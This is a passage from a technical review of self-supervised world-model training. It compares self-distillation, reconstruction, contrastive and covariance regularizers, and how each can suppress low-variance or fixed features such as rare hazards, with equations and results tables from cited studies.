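The two rates differ only in one exponent. Setting each rate to zero gives a final weight of $\rho^L$ for self-distillation and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for reconstruction. Adding layers therefore makes self-distillation suppress features with a low coefficient more and more strongly, but barely changes how strongly reconstruction suppresses them. The table compares the two features for a five-layer encoder. The last two rows show the variance each feature contributes to the representation, $w^2 v$.

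| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance between versions | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| Regression coefficient | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Final weight, self-distillation | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Final weight, reconstruction | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Contribution, self-distillation | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Contribution, reconstruction | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Reconstruction makes A larger than B in the representation, while self-distillation makes B about 100 times larger than A. As with the weak directions behind a projector, a probe might still recover A after self-distillation, but A would barely affect a planner that compares distances.

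Self-distillation does not always learn the feature with the higher coefficient first. When the starting weights are very small, the learning time depends mainly on covariance under both methods, and B takes twice as long as A. The coefficient affects the learning time only through a correction, which grows with the size of the starting weights and the number of layers.

For these two features, the equations give an exact crossover. Let $u = w^{1/L}$ be the weight per layer. Under self-distillation, A grows faster than B from the same starting point if

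$$1.0\,(1 - u/0.50) > 0.50\,(1 - u/0.91),$$

which means $u < 0.345$. Suppose that the combined weight starts at 0.001. With six layers, $u$ is 0.32 and A leads at first. With seven layers, $u$ is 0.37 and B leads from the beginning. Under reconstruction, A leads at first whatever the depth.

Littwin and colleagues also found the reversal in simulations with ordinary random starting weights. They trained five-layer linear networks on 100 features, arranged so that the coefficient fell as the covariance rose. Networks trained by reconstruction learned the features with the highest covariance first, and those trained by self-distillation learned them in the opposite order.

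The proofs require strong assumptions: all layers are linear, the starting weights are small and specially aligned, and the covariance matrices within and between versions are diagonal. With diagonal matrices, a feature in one version helps to predict only the same feature in the other. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to depart significantly from this diagonal structure. In a driving video, for example, a pedestrian's position helps to predict the speed of the cars.

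Unlike reconstruction, self-distillation uses a stop-gradient and measures its error in the representation, so the result also doesn't show that the stop-gradient alone causes the preference. The paper leaves open whether methods without self-distillation have the same preference.

### Noise, or a weak but important signal

The coefficient measures only how well a feature predicts itself from one version to the next, and it can be low for reasons other than noise. Suppressing features with a low coefficient is useful if they are noise. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), which presents a model for brain recordings, borrows the analysis on this basis and calls directions with a coefficient near zero noisy.

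A simple video model from Littwin and colleagues makes this concrete. Each frame contains a pattern with variance $a$, whose strength has a correlation of $\gamma$ from one frame to the next, plus noise with variance $n$. Then

$$c = \gamma a, \qquad \rho = \frac{\gamma a}{a + n}.$$

Suppose the pattern is a painted line that never changes, seen through a poor camera, with $a = 1$, $n = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$. This gives $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the values for feature A. Now suppose it is the position of a pedestrian who keeps changing direction, recorded without noise, with $a = 2$, $n = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. This gives the same $c$ and $\rho$. The training equations depend on the feature only through $c$ and $\rho$, so the encoder suppresses the pedestrian's position exactly as much as the blurred line.

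An engineer could tell these two cases apart by averaging frames. If the encoder receives the average of the last four frames, the line's coefficient rises to 0.8 because much of the noise cancels. The pedestrian's coefficient falls to about 0.45, assuming the correlation halves with each additional frame. This test identifies camera noise, but it doesn't show whether a fast-changing feature matters. That depends on whether the feature helps predict harm, and checking this requires data about outcomes that the training loss never uses.

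A high coefficient does little to protect a rare feature, because the feature's variance is small. Suppose a hazard is present in 1% of frames and usually stays in view, so that its coefficient is 0.95. Coded as 0 or 1, it has a variance of only 0.0099 and a covariance of about 0.0094. With very small starting weights, it would take about 106 times as long to learn as feature A under both self-distillation and reconstruction. In the two-weight model with weight decay, it would be lost at any $\eta$ above about 0.002.

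If the camera adds no noise, a fixed background has a coefficient of 1, the highest possible. Littwin and colleagues therefore suggest that the preference may help explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to slow and spurious features.

### Collapse early in training

In the *JEPA Policy* run, the loss fell rapidly while the representations collapsed. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar phase early in training and attributes it to an EMA that keeps the target encoder too close to the main encoder. Prediction is then trivial, and the loss can fall without the encoder extracting any structure from the data. The phase lasted thousands of steps on both images and sensor recordings, and ended when the encoder's updates outpaced the smoothing. The masking strategy also affected the risk of collapse.

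Papers on other systems disagree about whether an encoder can recover from collapse. In a model for heart recordings, *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026), one of the losses fell to 0.0007 early in training and recovered within a few epochs. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which learns from patient records, calls early collapse irreversible. In two runs without a warm-up stage, the spread of the representations fell below the paper's collapse threshold within 2,250 steps. These two runs are weak evidence that recovery is impossible. The team stopped one of them early, and later checks showed that its representations had mostly shrunk in scale while keeping nearly as many directions as a comparison model.

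Updating the target more slowly can help prevent collapse. *Diagnosing and Fixing Encoder Collapse in Tiny JEPA Code Transition Models* traces a failure after about 700 steps to a target that followed the encoder too quickly, and fixes it by keeping the target almost frozen. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) trains video models with a completely frozen target encoder. If a fixed target differs between inputs, a constant output can't match it perfectly, but the choice of target encoder then influences which features are worth learning.

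*Drive vs. Decay* finds, in a linear analysis, that the speed of the EMA doesn't affect whether a direction eventually collapses. This is still compatible with the previous finding, because a slower target delays collapse in the same analysis, and the delay may last longer than the training run.

What decides a direction's fate in that analysis is the ratio of growth to decay near zero. In the two-weight model without weight decay, the ratio is

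$$\mu = \frac{pc}{p^2 v} = \frac{\rho}{p}.$$

A direction escapes if the ratio $\mu$ is above 1. With a starting predictor weight of 0.7, feature A has a ratio of 0.71 and decays, while B has a ratio of 1.30 and grows. The predictor weight can't change quickly enough to correct this, because its gradient is proportional to $w^2$ and almost vanishes near collapse. A predictor that starts too large can therefore filter out low-coefficient features at the start of training. Weight decay makes escape harder, especially for features with little variance, because it adds the same amount to every feature's decay rate and theirs is already small.

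The team tested the theory on more than 800 small models trained on tabular data. The number of directions that the theory predicted would escape correlated with the effective rank after training, at about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on a third. They then designed a predictor that starts close to the identity, so it initially returns its input almost unchanged. In short ImageNet runs, this predictor raised I-JEPA's linear-probe accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%. Adding SIGReg instead gave 29.2%, and using both gave 32.2%. The theory may not explain this gain, because it covers only linear networks and, on images, its ratio did not separate the two predictors at the start of training.

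Mo and Tong argued in 2024 that an EMA alone doesn't reliably prevent complete collapse, and added VICReg's variance and covariance penalties to I-JEPA to make C-JEPA. After 600 epochs of training, C-JEPA reached 73.7% with a linear probe on ImageNet, against 72.9% for I-JEPA after the same number. On a measure of how well a model labels the regions of a scene, C-JEPA scored 48.7 and I-JEPA 47.6. These modest gains support adding a penalty, but they don't show that an EMA usually fails, since an I-JEPA with 72.9% accuracy has plainly not collapsed.

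Balestriero and LeCun object more broadly that teacher-student designs are under-specified, because degenerate embeddings can still satisfy their training criteria. But the more stable method doesn't always produce the best model. In *GURU* (2026), an automation system for engineering work, JEPAs trained with an EMA alone often collapsed and those trained with SIGReg generally did not, yet the best-scoring model used an EMA.

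### Losing the difference between plausible continuations

A feature can also disappear because the context allows several values for it. Suppose a model must predict the embedding of the missing word in "The operator left the valve ___", where "open" and "closed" are equally likely. As with the randomly coloured light, the best single prediction lies halfway between the two embeddings and represents neither word. The error falls to zero if the encoder gives both words the same embedding. The stop-gradient prevents an update from directly moving the two targets together, but the targets come from a copy of the encoder, so they can still merge during training.

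In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) studied this problem by training I-JEPA on 100,000 images and a similar model on 100,000 English sentences. The text model predicted the representations of one to five hidden spans per sentence, each up to five tokens long. Both models used an EMA target with $m = 0.996$.

The measure of ambiguity was the variance of the target representations across 16 plausible ways of filling each gap. For images, the variance was computed across altered versions of the hidden region. At step 9,340, the variance on held-out data was 0.0116 for text and 0.0059 for images. The text model then became unstable. Its effective rank on held-out sentences eventually fell from about 4.7 to 1.6, and the variance between plausible completions dropped to 0.0012. The encoder had probably stopped distinguishing the completions, since the sentences were as ambiguous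 as before. The same sequence appeared in five runs on different samples of sentences.

Dinh and Vo ran a larger comparison that helps to separate the effect of the regularizer from that of the training pairs. They trained several methods on three million sentences and tested the frozen encoders on deciding whether a film review is positive (chance is 50%) and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (chance is 33%). They made the training pairs either by hiding words in both copies of a sentence or by replacing words in one copy with plausible alternatives. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

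| Method | Reviews, hidden words | Reviews, replaced words | Sentence pairs, hidden words | Sentence pairs, replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 64.3 | 62.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| VICReg | 63.1 | 59.1 | 43.9 | 41.6 |
| BYOL | 50.2 | 61.8 | 34.3 | 44.0 |

When trained on pairs with hidden words, BYOL did little better than chance, while the two methods with explicit penalties learned something useful from the same kind of pairs. When words were replaced instead, BYOL matched the other two methods. Its failure therefore required both an update rule without an explicit penalty and pairs that left the missing content ambiguous. The JEPA, trained on hidden spans, scored at chance on both tasks (50.0% and 33.3%).

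However, preventing collapse was not enough to make a good text encoder. BERT, which is trained to assign a probability to every possible missing word, scored 81.9% and 59.7%. It can give "open" and "closed" a probability of one half each without treating them as the same word. Dinh and Vo point out that recent language models with a JEPA loss also keep a word-prediction objective of this kind.

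## Contrastive negatives

BYOL and SimSiam learn from positive pairs alone. Contrastive methods add negatives and train the encoder to tell an input's true partner apart from them. A feature reduces the loss only if it helps with this comparison, so the choice of negatives affects what the encoder learns.

### The InfoNCE loss

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. It resembles a multiple-choice question. The model receives an input $x$ and has to pick its partner $x^+$ from a line-up that also contains $M$ negatives. In the version that SimCLR uses, every embedding $f(x)$ has length 1. The partner has the score $s_+ = f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau$, each negative $x_i^-$ has the score $s_i = f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau$, and

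$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln p_+, \qquad p_+ = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The dot products measure how similar two embeddings are, and $p_+$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct candidate. A lower temperature $\tau$ makes the loss depend more on the negatives most similar to $x$. A collapsed encoder gives every candidate the same probability, so its loss is $\ln(M+1)$, or 6.93 with 1,023 negatives.

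Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, show that the loss splits into two parts as the number of negatives grows:

$$\mathcal{L} - \ln M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\Big].$$

The first part measures alignment and is lowest when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding. The second measures uniformity and is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if any encoder can achieve that. With $M$ negatives, the loss differs from this limit by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. Wang and Isola also trained encoders directly on simpler measures of alignment and uniformity, and these encoders did as well as contrastively trained ones or better.

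Like VICReg's variance penalty and SIGReg, uniformity leaves open which features the embeddings reflect.

### Which features lower the loss

Van den Oord and colleagues prove that, in an ideal model, a candidate with score $s$ has a value of $e^s$ proportional to

$$\frac{p(x^+ \mid x)}{p(x^+)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the candidate appears as the partner of $x$, and the denominator is the chance that it appears as a negative. A feature affects this ratio only if its value makes the candidate more likely to appear in one role than the other. Recording the type of machine can't help the model find the partner if every photograph in the line-up shows the same type. If each photograph shows a different type, the type is enough to identify the partner, and recording the colour of a warning lamp as well would add nothing.

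Encoding one feature can lower the contrastive loss, leaving less for other features to reduce. Suppose that a feature has $k$ equally common values and always agrees within a positive pair, and that the encoder records nothing else. Suppose also that the temperature is low enough for the model to give negligible probability to every candidate with a different value. If $m$ of the negatives share the partner's value, the model can't distinguish the partner from those $m$ negatives, so its loss is $\ln(1+m)$. The table gives the average loss with 1,023 negatives.

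| Information in the feature | Possible values | Negatives that match, on average | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 32 | 3.48 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Once the encoder records 15 bits that identify the image, every other feature together can lower the loss by only 0.02.

### Digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, ran the founding experiments on this kind of feature suppression. They pasted copies of a handwritten digit at nine fixed positions on each ImageNet photograph and trained SimCLR on the results. They also varied the number of different digit images in the training set, because the more there were, the better the digit distinguished one photograph from another.

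As the number of digit images increased, a linear probe became better at reading the digit from the representation and much worse at identifying the object in the photograph. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projector made almost no difference. A supervised network of the same kind, trained on the same pictures with object labels, lost little accuracy, so the objects were still visible and the architecture could encode them.

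In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, and filled them with the bits of a random number. The distortions didn't change this number, so both versions of an image shared it. Accuracy fell after a few bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Neither a larger batch nor replacing the negatives with a penalty that matches the encoder's outputs to a chosen distribution prevented this. BYOL was also affected in preliminary tests. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was much less affected.

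Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to saturation. Telling apart inputs that differ in $b$ bits takes a batch of about $2^b$ images, so 30 bits would require more than a billion. The failure isn't specific to negatives, so another anti-collapse regularizer wouldn't necessarily avoid it. Designers rely on distortions to destroy the easy features, which works only if they know what those features are.

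The experiment closest to a real hazard placed two digits on a blank canvas. One digit always measured 20 × 20 pixels, and the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. The table shows a linear probe's percentage accuracy on the fixed-size digit.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 40 pixels | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 |
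| 50 pixels | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 pixels | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| 80 pixels | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scored about 17%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR kept almost no information about the small digit once the other digit had nine times its area. Random crops can't explain the drop, because they miss the small digit equally often whatever the other digit's size. The number of objects doesn't explain it either, because SimCLR's accuracy stayed near 99% with up to eight digits of equal size.

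The result supports the worry about small objects, although digits on an empty canvas are very different from a street scene. An encoder can fail to represent a small object because a larger one beside it already identifies the image.

### Reaching the lowest loss without a feature

Longer or better training wouldn't necessarily recover the lost feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with unlimited negatives, an encoder can minimize the InfoNCE loss whether it keeps or drops a given feature.

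Suppose that each image has two independent features, A and B, each spread evenly over a sphere. The embedding lies on a sphere of the same dimension, and the distortions change neither feature. An encoder that copies A and ignores B has perfect alignment and perfect uniformity, and so does one that copies B and ignores A, so the loss is the same for both.

An encoder with a lower loss can represent some features worse. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on pictures that vary in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits pasted over them, lower loss correlated with better digit recognition and worse object recognition.

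Harder comparisons change which features the encoder learns. At high temperatures, Robinson and colleagues' encoders represented colour well and the other two features badly, and at low temperatures the pattern reversed. Choosing negatives that resemble the input had the same effect as lowering the temperature. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second theorem: if an input, its partner and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature. Hard negatives usually share the features the encoder already uses, so training on them pushes the encoder to learn new features and suppress the old ones.

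Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the comparison harder without holding any chosen feature constant. It moves the partner's embedding away from that of $x$ and the negatives' embeddings towards it, each by a small distance $\varepsilon$, which weakens the features the encoder currently relies on. In the formula, this subtracts $\varepsilon/\tau$ from the partner's score and adds $\varepsilon/\tau$ to each negative's. The final loss averages the modified and ordinary versions, so it still rewards the encoder for keeping its old features.

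The remedy improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the $R^2$ for predicting a measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

The remedy doesn't always work. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, compared it with ordinary SimCLR on three datasets. On the pictures with colours, shapes and textures, it raised accuracy on shape from 81% to 99%. On photographs of faces, it lowered accuracy on hair colour, smiling and gender by 1 to 5 points. On images that combined a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in an extra channel, accuracy on the photograph fell from 29% to 11%, where chance is 10%. A small shift in the embedding may not be enough when one feature dominates so heavily.

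### When the embedding is too small

If the loss permits many solutions, something else must determine which one the model learns. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that gradient-based training tends to find simple solutions, and prove what this implies for a linear encoder.

Their Theorem 5.1 uses the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse:

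$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

Consider an encoder with one output, which records a feature of variance $s$ with weight $w$. Leaving noise aside, its loss is

$$-2w^2 s + (w^2 s)^2.$$

This reaches its minimum of −1 when $w^2 = 1/s$, whatever the value of $s$. Every feature can therefore lower the loss by the same amount, but a feature with less variance needs a larger weight. If training finds the solution with the smallest weights, that solution uses the features with the most variance.

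The theorem extends this to an embedding with $p$ coordinates and data with $K$ features, where $p \le K$. A constant output also lowers this loss, so it counts as one more feature, with variance 1. If the feature that a later task needs isn't among the $p$ with the largest variances, then with high probability the solution with the smallest weights ignores it completely, although another solution with the same loss keeps it.

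For example, suppose a warning lamp has a variance of 0.3 and three irrelevant features have variances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The list is then 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. An embedding with four coordinates leaves out the lamp, but a fifth coordinate would let it include the whole list. An irrelevant feature is "easy" in this theorem if it varies a lot from image to image, and a rare hazard varies little because it is usually absent.

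Experiments with deep networks support this. Xue and colleagues added two random bits to CIFAR-10 images. Widening the network, which also enlarged the embedding, raised accuracy on the finer categories from 34% to 77%. The wider networks probably also had more capacity in their other layers, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole gain. The theory also has a gap, because researchers disagree about whether gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights for losses like this one.

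A larger embedding doesn't always help. In another theorem, Xue and colleagues assume that almost every image has its own irrelevant feature, and that the distortions preserve this feature but slightly alter the useful one. Under these assumptions, the solution with the smallest weights ignores the useful feature, no matter how many coordinates the embedding has. A video dataset comes close to meeting these conditions if each video has a different background that never changes during the video.

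### Negatives from other sequences

In recordings, the negatives can come from other sequences or from other moments of the same sequence, and speech researchers noticed early that the choice matters. A speaker's voice stays the same throughout a recording but differs from other speakers' voices. If all the negatives come from other speakers, the model can rule them out by voice alone.

Van den Oord and colleagues tested several choices of negatives on recordings of 251 speakers. They used a linear probe to identify which of 41 speech sounds the speaker was making.

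| Source of the negatives | Accuracy on speech sounds |
|---|---|
| Other recordings, mixed speakers | 57.3% |
| Other recordings, same speaker | 64.6% |
| Mixed speakers, including the current recording | 64.6% |
| Same speaker, including the current recording | 65.5% |
| Current recording only | 65.2% |

Accuracy was clearly lower only when the model could rule out most of the negatives by voice. Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) found a smaller effect in the same direction in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*. Taking negatives from the same recording lowered the error on speech sounds from 51.3% to 47.5% when the model predicted two steps ahead, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points when it predicted further. They reason that such negatives discourage the encoder from learning the speaker's identity, but they don't report how much speaker information the encoder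 lost.

The same problem appears in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to match positions from the same game, using positions from other games as negatives. Each game had its own maze, so the pattern of the walls was nearly enough to pick out the right candidate. The embeddings formed a tight cluster for each maze and contained little information about progress through the puzzle. The researchers fixed this by putting several pairs from each game into the same batch, so that some of the negatives shared the maze. Their method beat the earlier ones on four of five kinds of puzzle.

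### The moving dot and the pendulum

In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) made the most thorough comparison of the two sources of negatives. They wanted to know whether the preference for fixed backgrounds comes from prediction itself or from the choice of negatives in the loss.

The experiments used two quite different systems. One was the moving-dot task from *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, with the same SimCLR-style model. The other was a set of real 60-frame videos of a swinging pendulum, with DySIB, a model that compresses two successive frames into a few numbers and predicts the numbers for the next two frames.

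They added noise to every pixel and controlled how long it lasted. If $d_t$ is the amount by which the noise at one pixel differs from its mean in frame $t$, then

$$d_t = \alpha\, d_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is a fresh random value with a mean of 0, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise is new in every frame. With $\alpha = 1$, it is a fixed pattern that differs only between videos. Between these extremes, the noise has a correlation time of $t_c = -1/\ln\alpha$ frames, the time over which its correlation falls to about 37%. For $\alpha = 0.943$, this is about 17 frames, the length of a dot video. The earlier study had tested only the two extremes.

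When the negatives came from the same moment in other videos and the noise changed at every frame, both models' errors stayed close to those of a supervised network. With fixed noise, the error grew with the strength of the noise until the probe did little better than guessing. In the dot experiment, Gulati and Nemenman tried 50 random training settings for each condition and reported the setting with the lowest probe error, so the failure isn't due to an unlucky setting.

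On the pendulum videos, DySIB's embeddings formed a ring when it had only two coordinates, and position on the ring matched the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into a separate cluster for each video. Each video's embeddings still traced an arc that followed the pendulum's local motion, but the arcs didn't line up. The same angle therefore had different embeddings in different videos, and a probe trained across videos couldn't recover the angle.

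Gulati and Nemenman then took the negatives from other moments of the same video, and the ring reappeared. With fixed noise, the errors followed those of the supervised networks at every noise strength they tried, for both the dot and the pendulum. Because they changed only the negatives, this comparison isolates the effect of the contrast better than most of the evidence on fixed backgrounds does. However, they used the true positions to search for the settings, so someone without labels might not do as well.

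Same-video negatives still had one weakness, which was noise that lasted about as long as the video. In the dot experiment, the error peaked for such noise and was low for very short and very long correlation times. With a correlation time of 17 frames, the noise's correlation with the first frame's noise falls from 0.94 in the second frame to 0.39 in the last. The model can therefore use the noise to tell roughly how far a frame is from the start, which helps it pick the right one, but it can't do this with fixed noise.

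Stronger noise raised the peak error, although at moderate strengths the peak was barely above the error for changing noise. Longer videos lowered it. At a high noise strength, the peak error fell roughly as a power of the video's length, towards the error of supervised training, but it never disappeared. With negatives from other videos, the peak error stayed near that of guessing at every length, because a longer video still has only one background.

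Negatives from the same video also need to show frames that differ enough. A pendulum that hardly moves provides no useful contrast. One that swings through several periods returns to the same positions, so the loss pushes apart frames that show the same thing. Gulati and Nemenman studied two simple systems whose motion they could describe with a few numbers. They left open whether a similar change would help methods without negatives.

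*Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) finds that backgrounds fixed within each episode can dominate LeWorldModel's representation. It adds a contrastive regularizer that compares frames from the same episode and uses the amount of motion between two frames to set how similar their embeddings should be.

### What negatives from the same sequence remove

The change that removes a fixed background removes the reward for every other fixed feature as well. Suppose that the features that stay constant in a video contribute $a$ to the similarity between $x$ and each candidate. The other features contribute $b_+$ for the partner and $b_i$ for each negative. The probability of the right answer is then

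$$\frac{e^{(a+b_+)/\tau}}{e^{(a+b_+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(a+b_i)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{b_+/\tau}}{e^{b_+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{b_i/\tau}}.$$

Features that are constant across frames cancel in the contrastive loss. When embeddings have length 1, encoding these features raises the loss, because it leaves less of that length for features that distinguish the frames. This agrees with Robinson and colleagues' theorem about features that the partner and the negatives share.

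Some hazards last for a whole recording, such as a missing safety guard on a machine or a blocked fire exit. If negatives come only from the same recording, an encoder gains nothing by representing these hazards. This is an inference from the loss. Gulati and Nemenman did not test it, since noise was the only thing they held fixed within a video.

The closest measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who worked with still images. They trained an encoder, clustered the images by their representations, and trained another encoder with negatives only from the same cluster. Images in a cluster tend to share the features the earlier encoder learned, so the new one has to find others. They repeated this for several stages on the images that combined a photograph and a digit. The encoders mostly recorded the digit for the first few stages, but at a later stage the encoder suddenly switched to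 the photograph, and accuracy on the digit dropped. The method keeps both features only by joining the representations from all the stages, which requires storing and running several encoders.

An encoder can still learn to represent a lasting hazard if the hazard affects what happens next. Ice may cover the road throughout a video, but it changes how far a car slides after braking, so encoding the ice can help the predictor pick the right future frame. A missing guard has no such effect until someone reaches into the machine. Longer recordings can also help if they include the moment when someone removes the guard.

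The effect of ignoring a feature depends on the rest of the system, as the walls in Sokoban illustrate. The walls never move during a game, and Ziarko and colleagues treat them as context for the encoder to ignore, even though a plan must account for them to work. Their search still respects the walls because it uses the rules of the game to determine which moves are legal. A robot that plans entirely within its learned representation would have no such rules to exclude impossible moves.

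Drawing negatives from both the same video and other videos restores some of the reward for encoding what identifies the video. Suppose that each positive is compared with 16 negatives from the same video and 240 from other videos. A collapsed encoder has a loss of $\ln 257 \approx 5.55$. Encoding something that identifies the video rules out the 240 and lowers the loss to $\ln 17 \approx 2.83$, and only features that change within the video can lower it further. The speech experiments suggest that mixing can work. When the negatives came from several speakers and included the current recording, van den Oord and colleagues' probe identified the speaker 97.4% of the time, while accuracy on speech sounds stayed at 64.6%.

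When negatives come from a mixture of videos, the encoder can reduce the contrastive loss by identifying the video without representing the hazard. If the colour of the factory wall already distinguishes the videos, also encoding the missing guard does little to reduce the loss.

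## One encoder trained under different regularizers

Contrastive losses and covariance penalties can produce nearly the same encoder on photographs, but on video the choice of regularizer can determine whether an encoder retains information about a ball, a scoreboard or the obstacle that ends a game.

### Contrastive and covariance losses on photographs

Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, compare the two kinds of loss using a matrix with one column for each of $N$ images and one row for each of $M$ embedding coordinates. Let $k_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, and let $r_a$ be the values of coordinate $a$ across the images. Simple versions of the contrastive and covariance penalties are

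$$L_c = \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i^\top k_j)^2, \qquad L_{nc} = \sum_{a \neq b} (r_a^\top r_b)^2.$$

For any set of embeddings,

$$L_{nc} + \sum_a \|r_a\|^4 = L_c + \sum_i \|k_i\|^4.$$

For example, suppose two images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so $L_c = 2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$. The values of each coordinate across the two images form the vectors (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.48, so $L_{nc} = 2 \times 0.48^2 \approx 0.46$. Adding the fourth powers of the embedding norms, which sum to 2, to $L_c$ gives 2.72. Adding the fourth powers of the coordinate vectors' norms, which sum to about 2.26, to $L_{nc}$ gives the same total.

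The penalties are therefore interchangeable if the lengths of the rows and columns are fixed. If every embedding has length 1 and every coordinate has the same sum of squares, $L_{nc}$ and $L_c$ differ only by the constant $N - N^2/M$. Most methods control only one of these lengths. SimCLR fixes the length of each embedding, while VICReg and Barlow Twins control the scale of each coordinate. In practice, the other length hardly varies either. Garrido and colleagues took 1,024 images and a VICReg model with 8,192 coordinates, and scaled every embedding to length 1. The sum of $\|r_a\|^4$ was 128.19, compared with 128 if all coordinates had equal length and a theoretical maximum of about a million.

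They then turned VICReg into SimCLR one step at a time, training each version on ImageNet for 100 epochs. With a large projector, VICReg reached 68.1% accuracy. Replacing its squared penalty with SimCLR's exponential form gave 68.0%, and then comparing images instead of coordinates gave 67.9%. SimCLR reached 66.3% with its original settings and 68.6% after careful tuning. Part of its old disadvantage came from a bug in popular implementations, which divided the gradients by the number of processors. Enlarging the projector raised VICReg's accuracy by about 4 points, far more than any of these changes to the loss.

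Encoders trained with different losses also had representations about as similar as those of encoders trained with the same loss, as measured by linear CKA, a standard similarity metric. An earlier study had found much less similarity, but its encoders differed in their projectors and distortions. For photographs, the projector and distortions therefore seem to matter more than whether the regularizer compares images or coordinates.

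This doesn't establish that the encoders keep the same small details. Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so two encoders could score high even if only one keeps the colour of a warning lamp. The theorem covers only penalties computed from one set of embeddings, so it doesn't apply to losses that use actions or compare frames from the same video. It is consistent with the moving-dot experiment, where both VICReg and SimCLR failed on fixed backgrounds.

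### Three games and one encoder

Karmann and colleagues made the comparison on video. They kept the encoder, predictor, optimizer and training episodes the same and changed the method of preventing collapse. Their three games have clearly separate features:

- **Pong** has two bats that the agent controls, a ball and a scoreboard.
- **Dino** has a dinosaur that must jump over a cactus, under a sky with drifting clouds. A collision costs the dinosaur one of its hearts.
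- **Golf** has a ball that the player steers across a wooden surface, past sliding bars and a rotating cross. Hitting one of them freezes the game.

Each encoder trained on ten million four-frame episodes and turned every frame into 192 numbers. The games have only six to eight underlying variables, not counting velocities, so the representation had ample room for all of them. The probes were six-layer nonlinear networks. Starting positions and actions were random and independent, so a probe could not infer the bats' positions from the ball's.

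The team compared SIGReg, as LeWorldModel uses it, with inverse dynamics and with its own regularizer, DISReg. DISReg subtracts each frame from the next and passes the difference image through a second encoder. A small network predicts the embedding this encoder produces from the main encoder's representations of the two frames. SIGReg keeps the difference embeddings from collapsing, and a weaker SIGReg penalty acts on the main representation. A fixed background disappears from the difference image, so representing it doesn't help with the prediction. MotionJEPA, a JEPA trained with DISReg, needs neither the second encoder nor the small network after training.

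The table gives the errors for Pong, averaged over three seeds and normalized so that guessing the average gives an error of 1. The last three columns show the errors after a search over the regularizer's weight.

| Regularizer | Ball | Bats | Score | Ball, tuned | Bats, tuned | Score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SIGReg with stop-gradient | 0.174 | 0.331 | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
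| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.983 | 0.002 | 1.003 |
| DISReg | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | – | – | – |
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | – | – | – |

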